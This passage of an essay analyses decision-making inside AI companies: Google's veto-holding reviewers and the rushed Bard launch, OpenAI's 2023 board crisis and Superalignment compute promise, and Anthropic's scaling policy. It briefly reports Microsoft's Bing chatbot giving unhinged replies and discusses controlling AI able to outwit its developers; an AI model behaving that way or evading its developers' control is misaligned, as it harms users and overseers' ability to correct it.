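In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that when several people or institutions can each block a change, it passes only if all of them prefer it to the status quo. Giving one more person or institution a veto can therefore shrink the set of possible changes but cannot enlarge it.

Suppose a company can set access to its chatbot anywhere from 0 (nobody outside may use it) to 10 (everybody may). Access is now at 2, a small test. Each person has a preferred level and favours whichever option is closer to it. A lawyer who prefers 5 will accept any level between 2 and 8, because all of those levels are closer to 5 than 2 is.

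| Holder of a blocking right | Favourite position | Will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Product lead | 9 | Between 2 and 10 |
| Lawyer | 5 | Between 2 and 8 |
| Press officer | 4 | Between 2 and 6 |
| Safety reviewer | 3 | Between 2 and 4 |

If only the product lead and the lawyer can block a change, the company can go as far as 8. Giving the safety reviewer a blocking right cuts this to 4. Giving the press officer one as well makes no difference, because the reviewer is stricter. Counting the signatures on a launch form may therefore mislead an outsider, since four people who want much the same thing can be less of an obstacle than two people who want different things.

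Long chains of approval are still slow, even when each reviewer is lenient. If six reviewers decide independently and each approves 90 per cent of proposals, only 53 per cent (0.9⁶) pass all six, so the company turns down almost half of what its staff propose.

Real reviewers do not decide independently. If each of the six refuses a tenth of proposals, 90 per cent pass when they all refuse the same ones, and only 40 per cent pass when no two refuse the same one. The first pattern is more likely for a chatbot, because a single fault, such as inventing facts about real people, alarms the lawyers, the press office and the ethics reviewers. Google's reviewers also treated past decisions as precedents, so one refusal made the next more likely.

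Reviewers who approve most proposals can still, between them, block almost all the risky ones. Suppose 80 per cent of proposals are routine and each of six reviewers approves 99 per cent of those. The other 20 per cent are risky, and each reviewer approves 54 per cent of them, which still makes 90 per cent overall. About 76 per cent of all proposals now pass, but only 2.5 per cent of the risky ones do (0.54⁶). Such a company would launch new features every week but almost never a product as risky as LaMDA.

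Reviewers also respond to the same boss. *Former Googler pulls back the curtain on a bureaucratic ‘maze’* (Mollman, 2023) summarises an essay by Praveen Seshadri, a software engineer who left Google in January 2023. He wrote that disagreeing with the management chain was a "career risk", so everyone said yes to the vice president above them. If pressure from above raises each reviewer's approval of risky proposals from 54 to 90 per cent, the share that passes every review rises from 2.5 to 53 per cent, with no change in the formal process.

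### Old business against new

Blocking rights explain how a group can stop a change, but not why it would want to stop one that benefits the company. Garicano and Rayo (2015) surveyed economists' work on this in *Why organizations fail* and attributed much of the resistance to groups that benefit from the existing arrangement. Their examples include the New York Stock Exchange's struggle to introduce electronic trading and airlines' failure to build low-cost subsidiaries.

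Suppose a new product would earn a company $3 billion a year and cost an older division $2 billion. The company would gain $1 billion a year overall, so it could compensate the division's managers and still come out ahead. But once the product is on sale, the company no longer needs their consent and may stop paying. No contract can cover every way it might later cut their budgets or pass them over for promotion. Managers who foresee this will resist from the start, perhaps by stressing every risk of the new product and mentioning few of its benefits.

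Garicano and Rayo warn that they chose their cases from failures, and offer them as parables rather than proof of cause. The same warning applies to Google, where people looked for vested interests because a rival had beaten the company. If ChatGPT had failed, business schools might have taught the same reviews as an example of prudence.

### Code red

In December 2022 Pichai declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to work on AI products. The review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page returned for several strategy meetings at Pichai's invitation. According to the slides described by Khaleej Times, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", and intended to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take.

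Walker delivered the message to the review council, although his own department had some of the strongest reasons for caution. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group of reviewers, described the meeting to her staff in a recording quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Walker had told the executives that AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them said they would keep to their safety standards. Gennai suggested to her group that a product might now need to score only 80 or 85 per cent on fairness, rather than 99, but the threshold for child safety stayed at 100.

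On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, which ran on LaMDA. A promotional video contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, tumbled. An employee wrote on an internal message board that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended stopping the release. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

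Accounts differ on what happened to the reviewers' recommendation. Two people familiar with the process told the reporters quoted by Communications Today that Gennai removed it from the document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to advise for or against launching an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. She said she had passed the analysis up to senior leaders in product, research and business, who made the decision. On either account, the reviewers had no right to block Bard. If Gennai is correct, the leaders knew the risks and accepted them, but if her critics are correct, the leaders approved the launch without a fact they needed, much as GM's vice presidents put off the recall without knowing about the deaths.

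Tsebelis's theory needs amending for companies, because a president cannot abolish the senate for blocking a bill, but a chief executive can shorten a review, lower a threshold or call a product an experiment. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's point about delegation therefore applies to blocking rights too, because inside a company these rights last only while the boss has reason to respect them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave Pichai a reason to stop respecting them. It also made the status quo riskier for the departments themselves. An advertising manager who opposed a chatbot before the release was protecting the search business, but the same opposition afterwards might have lost that business to Microsoft, which was adding OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine.

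### Was the delay good for Google?

Defenders of the single-agent model can explain both the delay and the rush without mentioning departments. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Google's search business was worth $149 billion a year when ChatGPT appeared. Suppose chatbots would cost it 5 per cent of that, about $7.5 billion, and that Google's own chatbot could earn $2.4 billion from ten million subscribers paying $20 a month. Those two figures are invented, but they show how the choice changes:

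| | Google waits | Google launches |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has a chatbot | 0 | Loses $5.1 billion a year |
| A rival has one | Loses $7.5 billion a year | Loses $5.1 billion a year |

A company that cared only about money would hold its chatbot back until a rival released one, then release its own immediately. Google did almost exactly that. It also had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave bad replies, as became clear when its share price fell over one wrong answer. Microsoft, which launched first, soon had to limit how long people could talk to Bing because some of the chatbot's replies were unhinged.

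The defence explains Google's preparations less well. If Google was deliberately keeping a chatbot in reserve, it should have had it ready for when a rival released one. Instead, Google let LaMDA's leading developers leave and, by Brin's account, spent too little on computing power. A former employee told reporters quoted by Insurance Journal that engineers struggled to get access to the company's best models. Giving a few outside researchers access to LaMDA in 2020 or 2021 would not have reduced Google's advertising revenue either. Fear of another Tay better explains that refusal. A manager could suffer personally for a public failure like Tay, but was unlikely to lose their job over a chatbot the public had never heard of.

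A forecaster who assumed that Google wanted to protect its revenue and reputation would have been roughly right about when it would release a chatbot. To predict that Google would scramble to release Bard, the forecaster would also have needed to know how little the company's departments had prepared.

### The prediction that Google would stay behind

Seshadri's essay of February 2023 described a company that had "slowly ceased to function", with so many reviews and approvals that avoiding risk mattered more than serving users. Grant and Metz had reported two months earlier that experts thought Google could struggle against smaller competitors. That forecast looked sound for a while, but in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red because of Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). By May 2026,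 900 million people regularly used the Gemini chatbot, more than twice as many as a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google was also finding ways to use AI to make more profit from online advertising, a business that chatbots had been expected to ruin.

Observers then repeated the forecast. Google fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and in August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed Gemini, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. That autumn Google released four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), which competed with the best models from both rivals. Neon came out on 18 November.

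Google probably recovered partly because it changed who settled disputes. Until 2023 it had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, and disagreements between them had to go to Pichai. In April 2023 he merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, who could then settle such disagreements himself. Pichai also says he spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing power each project and team gets. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that in April 2026, when Gemini's coding was lagging, Brin ordered every Gemini engineer to use the company's AI agents for complex tasks.

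Money must have helped as well. Alphabet's yearly capital spending rose from $30 billion to a planned $180 billion or so, and a company that spends six times as much may improve its models almost however it is organised. Google changed its structure and its budget in the same years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Seshadri may still have been right about most of Google. Leaders can get one project they care about approved quickly while everyone else waits as before. The forecasters wrongly assumed that the project they were watching would have to wait too.

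### Two answers about self-improvement

By late 2026 Google had one AI laboratory and one product line, but it still gave the public different answers about whether AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* ("Google claims self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration", 2026) compared two of them. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October, found no significant overall acceleration. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 per cent of changes. An internal index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference could have been due to chance. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the company attributed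 to greater investment and computing power.

In the same week Google released a video in which Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, meaning its models were helping to build their successors. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that this was behind the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). According to Xataka, he also credited bets the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier.

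The statements do not necessarily conflict. AI can help engineers a great deal without the change showing up in six months of test scores, and Google had released more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke. The speakers also had different audiences. Describing a large acceleration in the safety report would have required a higher danger rating, weeks after a US congressman had announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Kavukcuoglu spoke while investors were worried about Alphabet's plan to spend about $205 billion that year, and they would have been glad to hear that the money was speeding up progress.

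A single person can tell a regulator one thing and an investor another, so the mismatch is consistent with Google being a single agent. But it complicates the second step of the forecaster's procedure, which infers the company's beliefs from its public statements. An outsider who read only the October report would have expected steady progress from Google, while one who heard only Brin would have expected progress to speed up. The report is the better guide because it gave figures that later reports can confirm or correct, although its conclusion rested largely on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists at the company.

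## OpenAI's board, November 2023: authority on paper and in practice

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas Google's reviewers could advise against releasing Bard but had no power over the executives who released it. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he was back in the job, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had lost their seats.

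### A company that put its mission first

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the charity's control, because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the charity would own anything beyond that (OpenAI, 2019). Only directors with no financial stake in the company could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

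The directors had no duty to make a profit for investors. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, quote OpenAI's advice to investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the main operating company but had no seat on the board. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any like-minded, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

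Someone who inferred OpenAI's goals from these documents would have expected a dismissal to go smoothly. The directors would name a successor, investors would complain without effect, and the staff would carry on because they had agreed in writing to put the mission first. The directors seem to have expected the same. In announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said the board anticipated "a seamless transition".

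### Friday to Tuesday

The best evidence about the next five days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that they had no single reason for doing so. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as describing "a pattern of behavior" that involved his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had sent the board a memo accusing Altman of consistently lying. The memo ran to 52 pages, and Murati had supplied much of the material, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board.

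Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. Three other directors had left earlier that year, reducing the board from nine to six, so a majority required four votes instead of five.

The directors announced Altman's dismissal on Friday. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a merger, which the charter's promise to help a like-minded rival might have justified, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,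 declined.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then hired Altman and Brockman and offered a job to everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. The share sale went ahead. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. They had the formal authority, but Microsoft,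 an investor without a board seat, had a good deal of the real authority.

### One letter, several motives

Three people who signed the OpenAI staff letter gave the court reasons other than trusting Altman or thinking the board was wrong about him. Although 97 per cent of staff signed, the letter therefore shouldn't be read as the opinion of a single agent.

Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her and had told different people opposite things. She still wanted him to stay because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Sutskever, who had written the memo against Altman, said he signed the employee letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she signed only because she thought the staff would otherwise end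 up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

Campbell had put her name to a threat to do the thing she was trying to prevent. Her choice makes sense once the options are set out. Suppose OpenAI had three kinds of employee, who ranked the possible outcomes like this:

| Employee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
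| Altman's follower | Altman returns | Everyone joins Altman at Microsoft | OpenAI carries on under someone else |
| Shareholder | Altman returns | OpenAI carries on under someone else | Everyone joins Altman at Microsoft |
| Safety researcher | OpenAI carries on under someone else | Altman returns | Everyone joins Altman at Microsoft |

The safety researcher sides with the board while all three outcomes are possible. But OpenAI can carry on under someone else only if enough people stay to run it. Once the followers look certain to leave, that is no longer possible, and all three employees prefer Altman's return to the move to Microsoft. They sign the same letter, although the follower and the safety researcher disagree completely about whether Altman should run OpenAI. The signatures show only that the employees preferred his return to the move. Unlike the three departments voting on a release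 in the earlier example, whose sensible individual rankings produced no collective choice, these employees make a unanimous choice despite their conflicting rankings.

The witnesses had reasons to make their signatures sound reluctant. All three testified two and a half years later, after leaving OpenAI, and by then Murati was running her own AI company. But her text messages from that weekend support her account. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and on Monday morning she asked Nadella to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

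Three witnesses also can't speak for 745 people, and many of the others had a simpler, financial motive. A 0.002% stake in OpenAI was worth about $1.7 million at the price Thrive was offering, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. Aprill and colleagues remark that the letter might have meant more if the staff had not stood to gain from the sale. Some people may have signed out of fear. Toner said in 2024 that many employees expected retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once 700 of 770 colleagues have signed, the other 70 are easy to identify, so later signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers thought than earlier ones.

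### Why an order needs acceptance

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the people who receive it accept it. Aghion and Tirole's model of delegation instead assumes that staff obey orders. Barnard wrote that people accept an order when they understand it, believe it fits the organisation's purpose and is compatible with their own interests as a whole, and are able to carry it out.

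Most orders meet these conditions so easily that people follow them without question. Barnard called this range of orders their *zone of indifference*. Colleagues encourage one another to follow such orders, because everyone who benefits from the organisation has an interest in its orders being followed. An employee who refuses to fill in a new expense form, for example, will get little sympathy.

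The order to work for a new chief executive fell well outside the range of orders that OpenAI's staff would accept without question. The directors gave staff one sentence of explanation, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, so it was hard to understand what he had done. Employees who signed a letter of protest thought the dismissal damaged OpenAI's purpose, and wrote that the board's handling of it had "undermined our mission and company". The dismissal also threatened their shares. They could have carried out the order, but only if enough colleagues did so too. Barnard expected social pressure to support the people in charge, but at OpenAI it worked against the directors.

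Murati's acceptance mattered more than anyone else's, because the directors had asked her to run the company. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board made its decision legitimate. Toner said Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that Murati's own support would make the decision legitimate. This fits Barnard's view that authority depends on acceptance by the people subject to it.

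Barnard's theory can become circular. If an order has authority when people obey it, a forecaster has to wait and see whether they obey. His four conditions are more useful, because an outsider can check some of them in advance. In November 2023 the pending share sale was public knowledge, and it gave reason to doubt that employees would find the dismissal compatible with their interests.

### When a threat to leave works

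People who dislike how an organisation is run can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave, but if leaving is too easy, those who care most go first and nobody remains to complain. Loyalty keeps people from leaving as soon and gives them a reason to try voice before exit.

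Murati had tried voice long before the dismissal. In September 2022 she gave Altman a written list of complaints, including that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos. The staff letter combined voice with a threat of exit, and it succeeded in two days. Such threats tend to work when three conditions hold:

- **The employer cannot easily replace the people who are leaving.** Few people in 2023 knew how to train a model like GPT-4. If all the signatories had gone, 25 people would have been left to run ChatGPT.
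- **They have somewhere else to go.** Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, and it publicly promised to match the employees' pay. They could have continued much of the same work within weeks.
- **They can act together.** A company can survive the loss of almost any one employee, so each person's threat carries weight only if others make it too.

When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, they had almost nowhere else to go because nearly all the jobs in their profession were with the federal government. They had rare skills and acted together, but President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept planes flying.

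Campbell's signature in 2023 helped overturn a board decision, but her uncoordinated resignation a year later changed very little. At the end of 2024, Piedmont Exedra reports, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. She saw no other job there that would let her do the work she thought the mission required, so she left. About half the team also left, but the company did not bring the team back.

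Coordination is also hard to predict because it can depend on a few people, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. Suppose 100 employees will each sign a letter only after a certain number of others have signed. One person needs no earlier signatures, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Everyone eventually signs. But if the person who needed one signature needs two instead, the letter stops at one name, although the staff's opinions have barely changed. At OpenAI, Murati's name at the top of the letter probably reassured hesitant employees, since she had been interim chief executive until the day before. OpenAI was also small enough, at 770 people, for most of the staff to learn within hours what their colleagues were doing.

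A threat also works only if it endangers something its target cares about. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The independent directors owned no shares, so the staff could not hurt them financially, and according to the letter, the board had told OpenAI's leaders that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". But Microsoft's offer meant that if OpenAI were destroyed, the same researchers would go on building the same technology for an ordinary company, with no charter and no board able to stop them, which gave directors who cared only about the mission Campbell's reason for giving in.

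### Did the board just do it badly?

The charter's defenders can reply that the prediction was sound and the directors carried out their decision badly. Boards regularly dismiss chief executives, and the staff usually stay. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the court that a charity's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's directors gave the public almost no explanation, even though Murati pressed them for a fuller one. They gave Microsoft hardly any warning, and they had not made sure that Murati would defend the decision before they put her in charge. McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup". That account was likely to spread because the board had said so little to counter it.

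Granovetter's example partly supports this reply. If Murati and Sutskever had defended the dismissal on Friday afternoon and shown colleagues the evidence they had collected, many people who signed on Monday might have waited. Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone else on the staff, so their signatures were probably the most damaging to the board.

But some of the mistakes came from the weakness of the directors' position. Toner said in 2024 that they acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them had he known. A board that could count on being obeyed would have had less reason to hide its plans from its executives. The directors also depended on the chief executive for most of their information about the company, which made it hard to build a case against him openly. A better explanation would not have removed the share sale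 or Microsoft's offer. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power inside the company and in Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

A better-prepared board might therefore have won, but that means the charter alone was not enough to predict the outcome. Whether the dismissal would last depended on what Murati would say to her staff, how much they stood to lose and what Microsoft would offer them, and none of this was in the charter.

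The single-agent model also fails if we assume that OpenAI wanted money. Public Citizen, a consumer group, came close to this assumption when it wrote to California's attorney general that the charity appeared to be "the subordinate partner". The assumption predicts Altman's return very well but not his dismissal, since a company that wanted money would be unlikely to have fired its chief executive while investors were waiting to buy its shares at a valuation of $86 billion. OpenAI's mission does explain the dismissal, but a forecaster who had to pick one of these goals beforehand would have got either Friday's dismissal or Tuesday's return wrong.

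### The trial's outcome

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the charity, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and Musk said he would appeal.

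The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, and the verdict did not settle who was right in November 2023. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for Musk's claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, all more than a year before the board dismissed Altman.

OpenAI had already changed its structure by the time of the trial. Since October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned 26 per cent of the company, and investors' returns are no longer capped. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its power on paper is about as strong as the old board's. The staff's power to resist has changed more. OpenAI had 4,500 employees by March 2026, and that many people would find it harder to produce a near-unanimous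 letter in a day. But a researcher who wanted to leave would have more companies to choose from than in 2023.

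## Two safety promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced an OpenAI research team called Superalignment on 5 July 2023, four months before Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman. The team would look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, they promised on OpenAI's behalf to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which for an AI developer is mostly time on specialised chips called GPUs.

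By the following May both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Its rival Anthropic also made a safety promise in 2023, to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, but that November it delayed its next model even though nothing required it to.

### A fifth of the compute

Observers in 2023 treated OpenAI's promise as a forecast of what it would do. The newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute" (*AISN #14*), and the South China Morning Post reported that the work would use a fifth of the company's computing power. Leike called this "not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Treating OpenAI as a single agent would have led to the same forecast. OpenAI had said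 that superintelligent AI might arrive within the decade, that it could cause human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. A person who believed all that would have had good reason to keep the promise.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that it went differently. Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to a fifth, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had ever told the team how to count the 20 per cent, and described three ways of reading it. Here they are with illustrative figures, as percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023:

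| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fifth in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The most generous reading of the promise gives the team four times as much as either of the other two readings. Under the least generous, the team would have been on schedule if it had received 1 per cent by the time OpenAI dissolved it, ten months into the first year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the actual share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

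The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI already had in July 2023. If its total compute doubled every year, a fifth of that amount would be 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026.

OpenAI says it is keeping its promise. In the summer of 2024 it told a group of US senators that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety. For example, stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice is safety work, but it does little to control an AI that can outwit its developers. The four years do not end until July 2027, so nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken the literal promise, and outsiders could not say so then either without figures for what each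 team has used.

### Sixteen budgets

Superalignment got its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reset every quarter. To keep a four-year promise, OpenAI therefore had to honour it in 16 successive budgets. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra, or "flex", compute. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its flex requests had failed, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

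Sutskever and Leike had made the promise, but they did not control the budget. The executives who did could break the promise without ever deciding to, by judging each quarter that another team needed the chips more. Intel's planners moved the company out of memory chips in much the same way, except that they followed a fixed rule, while OpenAI's executives used their judgement.

In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what happens when managers have this kind of discretion. They used the term *influence activities* for what people do to sway a decision that affects them, such as preparing presentations, cultivating the boss and choosing which results to show. Managers cannot simply ignore these efforts, because the people lobbying them are often the only ones who know what the work is worth. But the lobbying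 takes time away from the work, and slanted information can lead to worse decisions.

Two teams competing for spare compute can waste much of its value on lobbying. Suppose the compute is worth 100 working days, and each team receives a share equal to its share of the lobbying. A team that lobbies for *x* days while its rival lobbies for *y* gets compute worth 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) days. One more day of lobbying gains it about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² days, so it stops when that gain falls to the one day it spends. If the teams are alike, each lobbies for 25 days. Together they use up half the value of the compute, and each gets half of it, just as it would have if neither had lobbied. With five teams, each lobbies for 16 days, and together they use up four fifths of the value.

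Suppose there are two teams again, but a day of lobbying by the safety team counts for a third as much as a day by the product team. Both lobby for about 19 days, and the safety team's share falls from a half to a quarter, though its research is as valuable as before. Kahn's sources described a loss of this kind. They said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough "political capital" to win arguments over compute, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of them said the shortage then got worse. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start, which suggests the executives were not simply punishing it for Sutskever's vote.

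Companies can avoid some of this waste by taking a decision out of managers' hands. Airlines often let cabin crew choose their routes in order of seniority, because the choice matters a great deal to the crew and very little to the airline. Giving Superalignment a fixed fifth of the compute would have protected it in the same way. The drawback is that a fixed share cannot be adjusted when circumstances change. If another team makes a discovery, the chips it needs may be sitting idle in the safety team's allocation.

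McGrew and Murati may also have doubted that a team of about 25 people could make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's compute. But the team had far less than that when it was asking for more, and one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

### What gets funded

An essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, discusses how a company could neglect safety even if everyone who worked there cared about it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts by noting that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose a developer must choose between a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20 per cent of its market share. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it 10 per cent of that value on average and the safe option costs 20 per cent, so a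 company that followed its financial interests would gamble.

The essay describes several ways in which a company might make that choice against the wishes of its staff:

- **Hiring.** Suppose five applicants put the risk at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent, and only the two lowest want the job. The average estimate among applicants is 10 per cent and the average among staff is 4, though everyone is being honest.
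- **Replacing dissenters.** An employee who refuses to take part loses the job to somebody who will, so refusing achieves little unless colleagues refuse too.
- **Dividing up information.** If recognising the danger requires three facts, three teams that rarely talk can hold one each.

None of this has to be planned, and the author expects most of it to arise by itself. But the author offers the list only as proof that such a company could exist, and asks people with inside knowledge what really happens.

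Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who takes the danger seriously, replied in the comments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists Gao among the OpenAI staff who signed a petition to slow AI development. Gao agreed that hiring is selective, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave because of the stress. But Gao doubted that divided information explained much, saying that OpenAI had rarely restricted what staff could know, and that when it had, few people would have been more worried if they had known. Gao thought that teams in a large company stop talking to each other unless somebody works hard to prevent it, and that even teams that do talk rarely change course without pressure from above.

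The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Openness would fix secrecy, but it would do little to change teams that already have the facts and carry on as before. The General Motors case supports Gao on this point. The company's lawyers and engineers met to discuss the airbag failures in July 2011, and the recall came two and a half years later.

Gao's account of how OpenAI allocates resources closely fits Superalignment's experience. Gao wrote that safety work there gets "a huge boost" if its advocates can argue that it makes the models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product that millions of people use. Researchers choose their projects accordingly, so much of what they call alignment is about making the next GPT model behave. Superalignment was studying systems that did not yet exist, so it could make neither argument. Gao added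 that abstract research on making AI more capable suffers too, and that a company has to favour obviously useful work or waste its resources. If that is right, the budget was biased against distant problems in general, including how to control superintelligence.

After Leike resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Altman and Greg Brockman promised rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building. The company moved his team's remaining researchers into its wider research division. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it did not want to keep them isolated. By Gao's reasoning, researchers who work beside a product team will find it easier to get chips, but will probably use more of them on the product.

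Someone using the single-agent model could have correctly predicted the small share by ignoring the announcement and assuming that OpenAI wanted to grow. But a company that wants to grow also pays for some safety work, and Gao's account is a better guide to which work it will fund. The account is one employee's impression, and Gao labelled it a guess.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards for any model that reached one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company also committed to pausing development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

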